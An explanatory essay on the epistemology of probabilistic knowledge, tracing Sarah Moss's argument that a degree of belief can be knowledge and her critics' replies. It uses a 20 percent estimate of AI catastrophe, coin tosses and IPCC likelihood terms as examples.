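# Probabilistic knowledge: whether a degree of belief can be knowledge, and what it would take to know that AI catastrophe is 20 percent likely

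## What is it to know that something is 20 percent likely?

The sentence "AI catastrophe is about 20 percent likely" assigns a probability to a single event. Advanced AI systems will either bring disaster on humanity or not, and nobody can yet check which. Could anyone still know that the number is right? Probabilistic knowledge is knowledge of how likely something is, and philosophers disagree about what it would consist in and whether it exists as a distinct kind of knowledge. Much of the current debate goes back to Sarah Moss, who argued in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a degree of confidence can itself be knowledge.

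Knowing that AI catastrophe is 20 percent likely would take more than being 20 percent confident of it, since someone could have that confidence just because the figure sounded sober. It would also seem to take more than having good grounds for the figure. A traveller with an official timetable has good grounds for believing that her train leaves at six, but she does not know it if the railway moved the train to half past five this morning. Part of the debate is whether someone could similarly have good grounds for a figure like 20 percent and still not know that catastrophe is that likely.

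### Full belief and credence

Smartt (2019) explains in the review *Probabilistic Knowledge* that epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, describe opinions in two ways. On the older description, you believe something, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. This all-or-nothing kind of belief is called full belief, and what you believe is a proposition, a content that is true or false for each way the world could be. If you fully believe the proposition that it will rain on Saturday, you take rain for granted when you plan the weekend.

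On the newer description, opinions come in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, gives an example of why degrees are useful. Looking out at a gloomy sky, he rules out neither rain tomorrow nor rain every day next week, but he is more confident of rain tomorrow. A list of what his beliefs rule out would not include that difference.

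Credences are usually expected to be coherent, which means that they follow the rules of probability. A probability measure assigns numbers to propositions so that no number is below 0, the proposition that covers every possibility gets 1, and the numbers of two propositions that cannot both be true add up to the number of their disjunction ("one or the other"). For one throw of a fair die, the natural measure gives each face 1/6, so an even number gets 3/6. "Odd or less than 4" gets 4/6, because four faces (1, 2, 3 and 5) make it true. In Marshall's interview *saving wittgenstein credence knowledge and semantics*, Moss says that if your credence that Jones smokes is 0.4, your credence that she does not should be 0.6.

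Coherence is an easy test for a single number to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the probability axioms put almost no constraints on a person's initial credences. Someone with credence 0.2 in AI catastrophe and 0.8 in its absence is coherent, and so is someone with 0.9 and 0.1.

### Three readings of the number

A speaker who says that AI catastrophe is 20 percent likely might mean a chance, an objective probability that depends on the world and not on anyone's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a radium atom that will probably decay within 10,000 years, whatever anyone thinks about it. On this reading, the speaker believes that the current state of the world leaves a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

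She might instead mean an evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. The encyclopedia's example is that, given the seismological and geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. A similar claim about AI would be that the arguments and experiments to date together support catastrophe to degree 0.2. That claim could be correct even if nobody had yet weighed them.

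In *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, Bostrom imagines Lisa, who puts the probability of heads at 50 percent. She may just be giving her own credence, like someone who is not sure that it will rain in Canberra this week but thinks that it probably will. Or she may mean something stronger about the coin and its situation. Ordinary speech does not mark which of these is meant.

The readings can give different numbers for a coin that has already landed. Suppose you have checked that a coin is fair, and a friend tosses it and covers it before anyone looks. Just before the toss, the chance of heads was 0.5. Now it is either 0 or 1, according to *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the 1980 paper in which the philosopher David Lewis set out an influential theory of chance. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* reports that Lewis held that the past is no longer chancy.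 The chance of heads is therefore 1 if the coin lies heads up and 0 if it lies tails up. Yet 0.5 is plainly the sensible credence for you to have, and it is also the evidential probability on what you know, since nothing you have learned favours either side. Your actual credence could differ from all of these, since a strong hunch might have pushed it to 0.9.

Lewis also explained how credence should depend on chance. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* describes a case in which a coin has a displaced centre of mass and has come up heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, but you are still sure that the chance of heads on this toss is 50 percent. Lewis says you should then be 50 percent confident of heads, because the earlier tosses are evidence about this toss only by being evidence about its chance. The same reasoning applies to the covered coin if we distinguish the chance before the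 toss from the chance after it. You are sure what the chance was just before the toss, and you have learned nothing about the result since, so your credence should stay at 0.5 even though the chance is now 0 or 1.

Lewis thought that chance and determinism are incompatible. If he was right, and if the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that will happen, then the chance of AI catastrophe is already 0 or 1, just as it is for the coin under the hand. People who say "20 percent" do not seem to be rejecting determinism, which is some reason to doubt that they usually mean present chance.

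### What knowledge takes

Philosophers have developed most of their ideas about knowledge for full beliefs. One of the least disputed is factivity, the principle that only what is true can be known. Suppose a traveller reads an outdated timetable and believes that her train leaves at six. She does not know that it leaves at six, because it leaves at a different time.

But a true belief is not always knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player, Dylan, who guesses that the top card of a shuffled deck of 32 is the jack of hearts. He is right, but he did not know it. Before 1963, most epistemologists thought that a true belief was knowledge if it was justified. That year, Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has always owned one and gave Smith a lift in one that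 morning. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though she has no idea where Brown is. In fact, Jones has sold her car and is driving a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, and nearly everyone who has considered the case denies that it is knowledge. Philosophers now call cases like this Gettier cases.

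Philosophers have proposed two conditions, sensitivity and safety, to keep beliefs that are right only by luck from counting as knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been wrong. Your belief that you are in a coffee shop is normally sensitive, because you would not hold it if you were at the office instead. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong. Suppose Mary drives through a county where most of the apparent barns are façades. She happens to look at one of the few real ones and believes that it is a barn. Her belief is right but not safe, because she could easily have been looking at a façade.

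Both conditions have well-known problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jonathan Vogel's example against sensitivity. It seems you can know that not all seventy-two players in this year's Masters golf tournament will make a hole-in-one at a certain difficult hole in the first round. But if they all did, you would still have believed beforehand that they would not, so your belief is not sensitive. The encyclopedia also cites Avram Hiller and Ram Neta for a case in which a safe belief is true only by luck. Smith infers from her mistaken belief about the Ford that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. If Brown has no musical talent, Smith could not easily have been wrong, but she has no idea about Brown's talent and is right only by luck. So safety may be necessary for knowledge, but it does not seem to be sufficient.

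### Moss's thesis

As MacFarlane (2019) points out in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, hardly anyone would deny that we can know that it is likely to snow this week. He explains that the thesis that we can know probabilities becomes surprising when combined with Moss's account of what it is to believe such a thing. On that account, to believe that snow is likely is simply to have a high credence in snow. It is not to believe that the objective probability of snow is high, that snow is frequent in weeks like this one, that some body of evidence supports snow, or that some person is confident of it.

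Moss holds that a 0.2 credence in catastrophe can itself be knowledge that catastrophe is 0.2 likely. This is different from knowing chances, what the evidence supports, or one's own credences, all of which many philosophers would readily grant is possible. If you fully believe that the chance of heads before the toss was 0.5, your belief has an ordinary proposition as its object. It can be true, you can have good grounds for it, and the conditions of the last few paragraphs apply to it unchanged. The same goes for a full belief about what the evidence supports. Knowledge of one's own credence is easier still, since even the person who picked 20 percent because it sounded sober can know by introspection that she is 20 percent confident.

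On Moss's view, a person who is only 40 percent confident of rain may know that it is 0.4 likely to be raining, though she does not thereby know that it is raining. What she knows is then a probabilistic content (roughly, a set of probability measures) rather than a proposition. Still, the thesis goes against a long habit. In *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, Pavese states the standard assumption in epistemology that if you only partially believe something, you cannot thereby know it. Historically, as MacFarlane notes, philosophers reserved knowledge for full belief. Those who worked with credences, in the Bayesian tradition, spoke of justification instead. In the interview with Marshall, Moss herself calls her conclusion about knowledge "a radical claim", though she reaches it from a modest-looking point about what "unlikely" means.

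The difficulty is easiest to see with factivity. Greco observes that we ordinarily think of credences as more or less accurate, but not as true or false. Easwaran (2018), in a review also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*, calls this the biggest worry about the view and illustrates it with a walk to dinner. You may seem to know that the restaurant is probably to the left, and that seems enough to make walking to the right irrational. But the restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so in what sense can it be true that it is *probably* to the left? Safety and sensitivity raise the same question, because both depend on whether a belief would be true in circumstances other than the actual ones.

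Moss published *Epistemology Formalized* in the *Philosophical Review* in 2013. The book followed in 2018, a year after a symposium on its subject at the University of Hamburg. Moss first argues in the book that beliefs and assertions can have probabilistic contents, then extends the argument to knowledge, which Easwaran rightly describes as the more contentious step. MacFarlane presented his comments at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in February 2019, and *Reply to MacFarlane and Greco* (Moss 2019) answers both critics. In 2020, *Analysis* and *Res Philosophica* each ran a symposium on the book. Philosophie.ch lists Moss's replies from that year to Dorothy Edgington, to Pavese, and to Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek. Moss has since applied the idea to legal proof, and philosophers still debate the book's central thesis.

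### The case for doing without it

Someone who denies that credences can be knowledge can still agree that they guide action and that some are much better than others. She will say that coherence, justification and accuracy already cover what makes them better. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms. A credence is justified if it fits the evidence, and accurate if it is close to the truth. If no AI catastrophe ever happens, a credence of 0.2 in one will have been off by 0.2, and if one does happen, by 0.8. *Credal accuracy and knowledge* (2022) describes a movement in recent epistemology that treats the norms for credences as more basic than the norms for full belief, and many of its members take accuracy to be the fundamental norm. A philosopher who holds this view has no obvious use for knowledge in a theory of credence.

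In the covered coin case, your 0.5 credence is coherent and fits your evidence exactly, and you can't reliably get closer to the truth without lifting the hand. The denier asks what calling that credence knowledge could add. She accepts that you know the coin is fair and that nobody has looked, but those are full beliefs. When a forecaster says that AI catastrophe is about 20 percent likely, the denier will likewise ask whether the forecaster means a chance or the weight of some evidence. If so, there is a proposition that the forecaster may or may not know. If the forecaster is only expressing a 0.2 credence, we can ask how well they reasoned and, one day, how close they came, but on the denier's view there is no further question of whether the credence was knowledge.

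## What do we believe or assert when we call something likely?

Suppose tomorrow will bring exactly one of rain, snow or a dry day. You have a credence of 0.5 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.3 in a dry day. These numbers form a probability measure, and for the moment we can treat that measure as your entire opinion about tomorrow's weather. One neighbour's measure might be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another's 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

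On Moss's account, the content of "rain is likelier than snow" is the set of all measures that give rain a higher number than snow. To believe it, you only need your own measure to be in that set. Yours is, because it gives rain 0.5 and snow 0.2. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, takes "probably" to mean "more likely than not", so the content of "it will probably rain" is the set of measures that give rain more than 0.5. Your measure gives rain exactly 0.5, so you don't believe that it will probably rain, but the neighbour with 0.6 does.

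Full beliefs fit the same model. The content of the plain sentence "it will rain" is the set of measures that give rain probability 1. Easwaran reports that Moss calls contents like this nominally probabilistic, because they function much like ordinary propositions. "Rain is likelier than snow" is thoroughly probabilistic, since no proposition corresponds to it in that way. Strictly speaking, Moss's book uses probability spaces, which also specify which possibilities are open. Greco explains that the content of "it might rain" is then the set of spaces that include rain as a possibility.

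The probability measures in a belief's content are abstract mathematical objects, and as Easwaran points out, a believer doesn't have to understand them. A child who is more confident of rain than snow believes that rain is more likely, even if she has never heard of a probability measure.

Bayesians usually describe opinion with many attitudes to simple propositions. You can find rain likely, find it likelier than snow, or find it as likely as snow given a cold night. Moss's account uses only one attitude, belief, and puts the complexity into what you believe. Easwaran came to accept this once he saw that it could simply be the most useful way to theorise about opinion, language and knowledge together, whether or not it describes what is in anyone's head.

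### What these contents can express, and when they conflict

In *Believing Probabilistic Contents*, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2019) give an example of Moss's in which the choice matters. Two people think that the Greenland ice sheet is between 60 and 90 percent likely to melt. One of them does some research and narrows her range to between 70 and 80 percent. We would naturally say that she now believes something the other does not. On Moss's account, that is literally true, because she believes a new content. If the only relevant content is the proposition that the ice sheet will melt, we have to read the remark as shorthand for a change in her attitude to that proposition.

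Campbell-Moore and Konek think the model is useful whether or not probabilistic knowledge is possible. They represent a person's whole state of opinion as the set of all the contents she believes, which is a set of sets of probability measures. This matters for people with imprecise credences, because no single measure captures their opinions. It adds nothing for someone with one precise measure, since she believes exactly the contents that contain it.

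Suppose a football fan thinks that a win is at least as likely as a draw, that a draw is at least as likely as a loss, and that a win is no more likely than the other two results combined. A range of probabilities for each result would not fully capture her opinion. Her rankings allow anything from 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, from 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and from 0 to 1/3 for a loss. But a probability measure that assigns 1/3 to a win, 1/2 to a draw and 1/6 to a loss fits all those ranges, and it makes a draw more likely than a win. Moss's model rules this measure out, because one of the contents the fan believes is the set of measures on which a win is at least as likely as a draw.

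In another of their examples, you know that a coin has the same face on both sides, but not which face. You believe that either heads has probability 1 or tails does. Someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias doesn't believe this. But each of you wants only bets that win whether the coin lands heads or tails, so we can't tell you apart by recording only which single bets each of you would want. Campbell-Moore and Konek conclude that sets of sets of measures can express at least as much as every other current model of imprecise opinion.

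The model also seems to explain easily why incoherence is irrational. If you are 80 percent confident of rain and 80 percent confident of no rain, you believe two contents that have no probability measure in common. Moss can say that you are irrational because your beliefs are inconsistent, just as you would be if you fully believed both that it will rain and that it will not. Campbell-Moore and Konek reply that this assumes that believing inconsistent contents is irrational, which still needs an argument. Their reply is fair, since the two contents conflict only because Moss allows nothing but probability measures into a content.

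They offer an argument from betting. If you believe that rain is 80 percent likely, you will find it attractive to bet on rain when you stand to win 90p or lose £1.10. If you also believe that no rain is 80 percent likely, you will find the opposite bet attractive on the same terms. If you take both bets, you lose 20p whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and many regard being open to one as a sign of irrationality.

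The Dutch book argument rules out only some inconsistent sets of beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Konek prove that a Dutch book against you exists exactly when some finite number of your beliefs remain inconsistent after you enlarge each content to include its boundary and every weighted average of its members. A content that fixes one number for one proposition, such as "rain is 0.4 likely", already includes its boundary and averages, so the argument covers conflicts among a finite number of such beliefs. But suppose you believe both that two coins are independent and that they are not. No probability measure fits both beliefs, yet neither belief makes any interesting bet attractive, so nobody can make a Dutch book against you. Averaging hides the conflict, because an average of measures on which the coins are independent can be one on which they are not. For example, the coins are independent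 on a measure on which both certainly land heads, and on one on which both certainly land tails, but if you average the two, you get a measure on which the coins always match.

Inconsistency is not always an obvious fault, either. In another of Campbell-Moore and Konek's cases, you think that a dart is more likely to hit a thin line than a single point, but not by any positive amount, however small. No measure with ordinary real numbers fits all of those beliefs, but they do not find it obvious that you are irrational.

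### From belief to assertion and knowledge

Moss extends these contents from belief to assertion and knowledge using what Greco calls two seeming truisms: people can say what they believe, and when all goes well, they know what they are talking about. If a friend tells you that it will rain on Saturday and you believe her, what she believes, what she says and what you come to believe all seem to be the same thing. Greco notes that Moss called this the "package delivery" model of communication in earlier work. Moss also adopts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's idea that you should believe or assert something only if you know it.

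Suppose your friend is 0.7 confident of rain and says, "It will probably rain." If she is sincere, she asserts what she believes, so her assertion has a probabilistic content if her belief does. And if she should assert that content only when she knows it, it must also be something a person can know. Greco says that Moss instead argues for probabilistic belief, assertion and knowledge separately, and treats each as support for the others.

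The truisms alone cannot establish that what we believe, assert or know is probabilistic. Someone who thinks that your friend really believes a proposition about what the evidence supports can also accept the truisms, since your friend could assert and know that proposition too. But the truisms do give people who accept probabilistic contents for belief a reason to accept them for assertion and knowledge. Greco doubts that ordinary propositions could explain as much as probabilistic contents do, though he has not made up his mind. He is sure, however, that anyone who models opinions as probabilistic contents should expect people to express those opinions in language.

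Moss compares an assertion to a proposal that the hearer's credences should have a certain property. If you start with credences of 0.5 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.3 in a dry day, and come to believe your friend's remark that it will probably rain, your credence in rain will end up above 0.5. The remark's content doesn't settle whether it should be 0.55 or 0.9, or how to divide the rest between snow and a dry day. Greco describes the effect on the conversation as narrowing the set of probability spaces that it leaves open. If your friend adds that snow is more likely than a dry day and nobody objects, the conversation still allows probabilities of 0.6 for rain, 0.3 for snow and 0.1 for a dry day, but it rules out 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

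The content of a plain sentence like "it is raining" includes only measures that give rain probability 1, so a trusting hearer should apparently become completely certain of rain. In the 2015 paper, Moss agrees that this would be too much, since a person with full credence in rain would bet on it at any odds and could never lower her credence by updating on new evidence. She suggests that the hearer only has to treat rain as certain for practical purposes, so that becoming certain would not change the hearer's preferences among the options being considered. According to Easwaran, the book explains ordinary talk of belief and knowledge as loose speech. When we say that a meeting starts at precisely 3:00, we mean that it starts close enough to 3:00 for present purposes, and when we say that someone believes that Paris is the largest city in Europe, we similarly mean that she is close enough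 to certain.

### Mixed sentences

Some sentences are partly about the world and partly about how likely something is. MacFarlane gives the example "Either the snow plows went out or it's likely that there were many accidents." The first half seems to have an ordinary proposition as its content, and the second half has a set of probability measures. Moss makes them match by applying an unspoken certainty operator, C, to the first half. C turns a proposition into the set of measures that give it probability 1, so the first half amounts to "It's certain that the plows went out."

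But people often say such sentences when their credences support neither half. Suppose the speaker is 0.7 confident that the plows went out. She gives many accidents a probability of 0.1 if they did and 0.8 if they did not. Her overall credence in many accidents is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.31. She is not certain that the plows went out and does not think that many accidents are likely, yet the sentence seems fine for her to assert.

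Moss explains this with partitions. A partition is a set of propositions that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, like the possible answers to a question. On her account, words such as "or", "might" and "probably" depend on a partition set by the context. Here the question is whether the plows went out. We test the sentence by asking what the speaker's credences would be if she learned each answer. She would be certain of the first half if she learned that the plows went out, and 0.8 confident that there were many accidents if she learned that they did not. Either way she would believe one half of the sentence, so she believes the whole sentence now.

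In the 2015 paper, Moss gives similar rules for the other words. You believe something might be so if at least one answer would lead you to believe it, and that it must be so if every answer would. You believe it is probably so if your credences in the answers that would lead you to believe it add up to more than 0.5. When the partition is trivial, with a single answer that covers every possibility, "might", "must", "or" and "not" constrain your credences as they stand.

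The certainty operator, C, creates a problem for negation. If C is attached to "John smokes" within "John does not smoke", and the partition is trivial, the sentence means only that you are not certain that he smokes. Someone 0.9 confident that he smokes would then believe that he does not. To avoid this, Moss applies "not" to the proposition first and adds C afterwards, which means that "not", "and" and "or" each need an ordinary meaning as well as a probabilistic one. She admits that this makes the theory less simple, but points out that "and" already joins whole sentences in "John is young, and Mary is young" and names in "John and Mary are young."

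### When it might be probable

Partitions are most useful when one probability word governs another, as in MacFarlane's example, "It might be probable that Kenny is here." Suppose your credence that Kenny has finished his book is 0.3. You are 0.9 confident that he is here if he has finished, and 0.2 confident if he has not. Your overall credence that he is here is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41, so you don't believe that he is probably here. But a "yes" to the question whether he has finished would raise your credence to 0.9, so you do believe that it might be probable that he is here. On Moss's account, this is a weaker belief than the belief that he is probably here, which matches intuition.

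Moss thinks that such sentences can also show how much evidence supports a credence. Suppose Liem likes green shirts. His father, Eric, has checked his shirt on 800 days and seen green on 500, while Liem's friend Madeleine has checked on 8 days and seen green on 5. Neither has seen him today, and both are 0.625 confident that he is wearing green. Eric can say that Liem is definitely likely to be wearing green, but Madeleine would do better to say that it might be probable that he is. The relevant partition consists of hypotheses about how much Liem likes green. Eric puts nearly all his credence in hypotheses on which green is likely, while Madeleine has to take seriously some on which it is not, such as that Liem prefers red and all his red shirts were in the wash that week.

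MacFarlane calls the approach elegant, but he thinks it predicts readings that nobody hears. If someone has rolled a fair die and you have not seen the result, it seems right to say, "If it landed on a low number, it probably landed on an odd number", since two of the three low numbers are odd. The partition into low and high numbers gives this result. But "which face?" is an equally natural question, and with the six-face partition you should reject the conditional, because the die might have landed on 2, which is low but not odd. MacFarlane imagines a character who rejects it for this reason, and comments that he just sounds like a sophist. The six-face partition should also make it fine to say that it might be probable that the die came up 4, but to MacFarlane, saying so suggests that the die might be loaded.

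He is also suspicious of a hidden element that speakers have no way to state. We can usually say which group we mean by "everyone", but adding "speaking to the question which of its six sides the die landed on" does not make the odd remark about 4 sound better. Naming a different question for each half of "It's not probable that it landed on an even number, but it might be probable" does not make that sentence acceptable either.

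Moss had anticipated some of this four years earlier. She argued that someone who thinks a word's meaning depends on context need not give exact rules for what the context supplies, because the relevant facts may be too subtle for any theorist to state. She also noted that hearers avoid interpretations that make some of the speaker's words redundant. This would account for the remark about 4. On the six-face partition, "it might be probable that it came up 4" means no more than "it might have come up 4", so a hearer will look for another meaning, such as that the die might be loaded.

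The conditional about low numbers is harder for Moss to handle. She holds that an "if" clause usually raises the question of whether the clause is true, and that the context's partition should then be fine enough to answer it. The six-face partition meets this condition, since each face settles whether the number is low. Moss also thinks that raising a new possibility can make it hard to stand by a conditional, much as "What about the mustard?" makes it hard to stand by "There is nothing in the fridge." But mentioning the 2 doesn't make it hard to stand by this conditional. MacFarlane seems to be right that the account needs some further limit on partitions. Easwaran thinks the most troubling question the theory leaves open is how context selects a partition.

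Moss partly answers the question of whether speakers can make the partition explicit. Suppose some colleagues have given informal opinions about whether a department will probably hire Alice, and several formal letters also address the question. At least one colleague and at least one letter writer say that she is a probable hire. You can then say, "However you look at it, Alice might be a probable hire." Moss takes "however you look at it" to range over different partitions, just as "everywhere John goes" ranges over places in "Everywhere John goes, the local bar is closed." If Moss is right, speakers can generalise about partitions, even if they have no natural way to name a particular one.

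On MacFarlane's own account, the content of a sentence is a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world and an information state. The sentence about the plows holds at a pair if the plows went out in that world or the information state makes many accidents likely, so he needs no certainty operator to join the two halves. But whether it is probable that Kenny is here depends only on the information state, so on this account "it might be probable" is equivalent to "it is probable".

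MacFarlane accepts this and attributes the contrary impression to a mistake in reasoning. People reason that Kenny is probably here if he finished his book and probably not if he didn't, and that he might or might not have finished. They conclude that it might be that he is probably here, and it might be that he probably isn't. MacFarlane considers the argument invalid but easy to fall for, because it has the same form as many good ones. On Moss's account, the argument is good on one reading. MacFarlane's explanation might also cover Eric and Madeleine. But Madeleine's cautious wording seems to convey real information about her evidence, and it would be odd if that depended on a logical mistake.

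The dispute does not affect simpler sentences. For "it is 0.4 likely to be raining", the world in each of MacFarlane's pairs makes no difference, and Moss needs only the set of measures that give rain a probability of 0.4.

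## Why think that a credence can be knowledge?

One of Moss's arguments for probabilistic knowledge starts by taking some ordinary reports at face value. If Ann has studied the forecasts and says it will probably rain this weekend, most of us would say she knows it will probably rain. We say similar things with other verbs: Ben remembered that the shop would probably be shut, Carla saw that the ladder might slip, and Dev realised that he had probably missed his train.

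When we report that Ann knows that it is raining, we relate her to the content of "it is raining". It is natural to treat "Ann knows that it will probably rain" the same way. If Moss is right about the content of "it will probably rain", what Ann knows is a set of probability measures. In a more complicated example from the abstract of Moss's book, you can know that if it is raining, it is probably cloudy.

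The argument works only if such reports are literally true, and people sometimes use "know" loosely, as when a football fan says after a defeat that she just knew her team would lose. But we also sometimes deny that a person knows something is probable. If Ann had drawn her forecast out of a hat, we would say that she didn't know it would probably rain, even if every meteorologist agreed with her. It would be odd for us to make this distinction so readily if we only ever used "know" loosely before "probably".

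The more serious doubt is about the contents. A contextualist thinks that "it will probably rain" expresses a proposition about how strongly some body of evidence supports rain, and that the context determines which evidence is relevant. Moss replies that this gets the subject matter wrong, because what Ann knows is about the weather, not about anybody's evidence. Her reply has some force but isn't decisive. Whether "it is three o'clock" is true depends on the time zone, yet a child can say it without talking about time zones or having heard of them. The contextualist could claim that the truth of Ann's remark similarly depends on evidence, even if she doesn't notice. So the argument from speech is only as strong as the case for probabilistic contents.

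### "Very likely" in climate science

Konek, in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, applies the same reasoning to science. His examples come from the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. One finding is that heat waves will very likely occur more often and last longer during this century. Another is that, unless governments do more to cut emissions, the world in 2100 will more likely than not be over 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. If the panel's models are reliable, it seems right to say the scientists know these things. But climate research often changes how confident scientists are of an outcome without giving them enough evidence to fully believe it will happen. Konek concludes that science can produce knowledge without producing full belief.

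The 4°C finding is the better example for him, because someone 55 percent confident of 4°C of warming surely does not fully believe it will happen, while someone more than 90 percent confident of longer heat waves may well fully believe they will happen.

The Sixth Assessment Report is still the latest complete one. Experts had until 2 October 2026 to review a first draft of the next report's physical science volume (IPCC, 2026). Allan, Arias and colleagues still use this vocabulary in the 2021 volume's *Summary for Policymakers*. They find it "very likely" (a probability of 90 to 100 percent) that human influence contributed to surface melting of the Greenland Ice Sheet over the previous two decades, and "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent) that hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s. The IPCC defines "about as likely as not" as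 33 to 66 percent.

These definitions fit Moss's account. The content of the Greenland finding would be the set of measures that give human influence on the melting a probability of at least 0.9, so scientists with credences of 0.93 and 0.97 would both believe it. The finding is also hard to read as a claim about present chance. The melting has already happened, so if Lewis was right that the past is no longer chancy, the present chance that humans contributed to it is either 0 or 1.

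But the definitions don't rule out a reading in terms of evidence. The IPCC describes the percentages as the "assessed likelihood" of an outcome, and bases every finding on an evaluation of the evidence and how far it agrees. On this reading, the scientists fully believe that the evidence supports human influence to a degree of at least 0.9. That full belief could be the knowledge in question, so Konek's example would no longer show that a credence can be knowledge. He has a separate argument, which doesn't depend on climate science, that beliefs about chance and evidence cannot play this role.

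It is also unclear whose credence a finding expresses. IPCC reports go through several rounds of review, first by experts and then by governments and experts together, so the final wording may not match any one person's confidence. Konek avoids this problem by asking what the scientists, rather than the panel, know.

Allan and colleagues give no likelihood for human influence on ice loss in Antarctica, reporting only limited evidence with medium agreement. Many climate scientists presumably still have a credence about it. So Allan and colleagues distinguish between having a credence and being in a position to report a probability. That resembles the distinction Moss needs, though someone who denies that credences can be knowledge could say that it only separates better justified credences from worse justified ones.

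### Learning without becoming certain

Justified credences can come directly from experience. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She gets the impression that it is green, but concedes that it might be blue or, much less probably, violet. Suppose looking changes her credences from 0.3 in green, 0.3 in blue and 0.4 in violet to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. She has learned something about the cloth without becoming certain of its colour.

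The change affects her other opinions too. Suppose she thinks the cloth is 0.8 likely to sell tomorrow if it is violet and 0.4 likely if it is green or blue. Before looking, her credence that it would sell was 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.42. Philosophers call this kind of change a Jeffrey shift.

It seems more natural to say that the experience changed her credences directly than that it made her certain of a different proposition, that the cloth looks greenish. "Greenish" seems too vague to explain why her credence in green should be 0.7 and not 0.6. She may also have been thinking only about what colour the cloth was, and have formed no opinion about how it looked.

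Credences formed in this way can be justified or unjustified. Someone who saw the same cloth in the same light would be making a mistake if she became 0.9 confident that it was violet because she badly wanted it to be. Konek also asks when a Jeffrey shift counts as learning. A drug might move your credences to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 too, but you shouldn't revise your opinion about tomorrow's sales because of that. When an experience makes you certain of a proposition, philosophers who identify evidence with knowledge can say that you have learned something if you have come to know the proposition. Konek suggests that, similarly, you learn something from a Jeffrey shift exactly when your new credences are probabilistic knowledge.

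He offers this only as a hypothesis. An obvious alternative is that you have learned something when the experience justifies your new credences. The cloth example shows that seeing can justify a credence without making anything certain, but not that the credence is knowledge.

In her book, Moss makes a broader and stronger comparison between credences and full beliefs. She argues that both come from testimony, perception, inference, memory and purely a priori thought, as Smartt (2019) reports in *From Outside of Ethics*. Full beliefs from these sources are often knowledge, so anyone who denies that credences from them can be knowledge should explain why. It would be strange if the woman's eyes could give her knowledge in daylight but only a justified opinion by candlelight, when she uses them equally well both times.

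### Three credences that are right by luck

Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona was justified and true, but it was not knowledge. Moss argues that credences can fail to be knowledge in the same way, and she and Konek give several examples.

Here is a version with numbers of an example from Moss's 2013 paper *Epistemology Formalized*. A biologist wonders whether the next fly from a colony will have long wings. An assistant brings her 100 specimens, 80 of which have long wings, and she becomes 0.8 confident that the next fly will too. The specimens are typical of the colony and the assistant she happened to ask is honest, but most of her assistants are disgruntled and would have picked specimens to mislead her.

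The biologist's credence fits her evidence and matches the proportion of long-winged flies in the colony, but these two facts are not securely connected. She could easily have been wrong, like the driver who happened to look at one of the few real barns.

In the next case, which Smartt quotes from Moss's book, Alice and her friend Bert take part in a psychology study. The experimenters inject some participants with adrenaline and others with saline, then send them all to meet their friends. Alice gets adrenaline, but nobody tells her what the injection was or what the study is about. When she meets Bert, she notices her fluttering nerves and becomes highly confident that she finds him attractive, and in fact she probably does.

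Alice's credence is reasonable, since nervousness is a common sign of attraction and she has no reason to suspect the injection. It also seems correct. But her nervousness comes from the adrenaline, and she would presumably have felt much the same if she had found Bert rather plain.

Konek adapts an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Mary has very good but not perfect eyesight. She comes home with her daughter, glances at a man slouched in a chair by the fire, and whispers that Daddy is probably sleeping. The man is her husband Bob's brother, Rob, who looks like Bob and who Mary thought was out of the country. By luck, Bob is also in the living room, dozing in a chair along the far wall where she can't see him. Mary is highly confident that Bob is asleep in the living room. Her evidence supports this, and her credence is accurate because he is asleep there, though she hasn't seen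 him.

### Is a full belief to blame?

A conservative who reserves knowledge for full belief can agree that something has gone wrong in all three cases, but trace the problem to a full belief in the background. Mary falsely believes that the man by the fire is Bob. Alice falsely believes that seeing Bert caused her nerves. The biologist correctly believes that her specimens are a fair sample, but she doesn't know it, given who else works in her laboratory. On this view, each credence is flawed because it rests on a full belief that isn't knowledge, and the credences themselves can't be knowledge.

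This explanation works well for Mary. She seems to take for granted that the man is her husband, and she expresses doubt only about whether he is asleep. If hers were the only example, the conservative would have a good case.

Moss answers that people in such cases need not have the full beliefs that the conservative attributes to them. Alice might form no opinion about what caused her nervousness and go straight from it to a high credence that she finds Bert attractive, much as the woman with the cloth went straight from how it looked to her credences about its colour. Or Alice might think that attraction is the most likely cause but that too much coffee is another possibility. Either way, she does not fully believe that Bert made her nervous.

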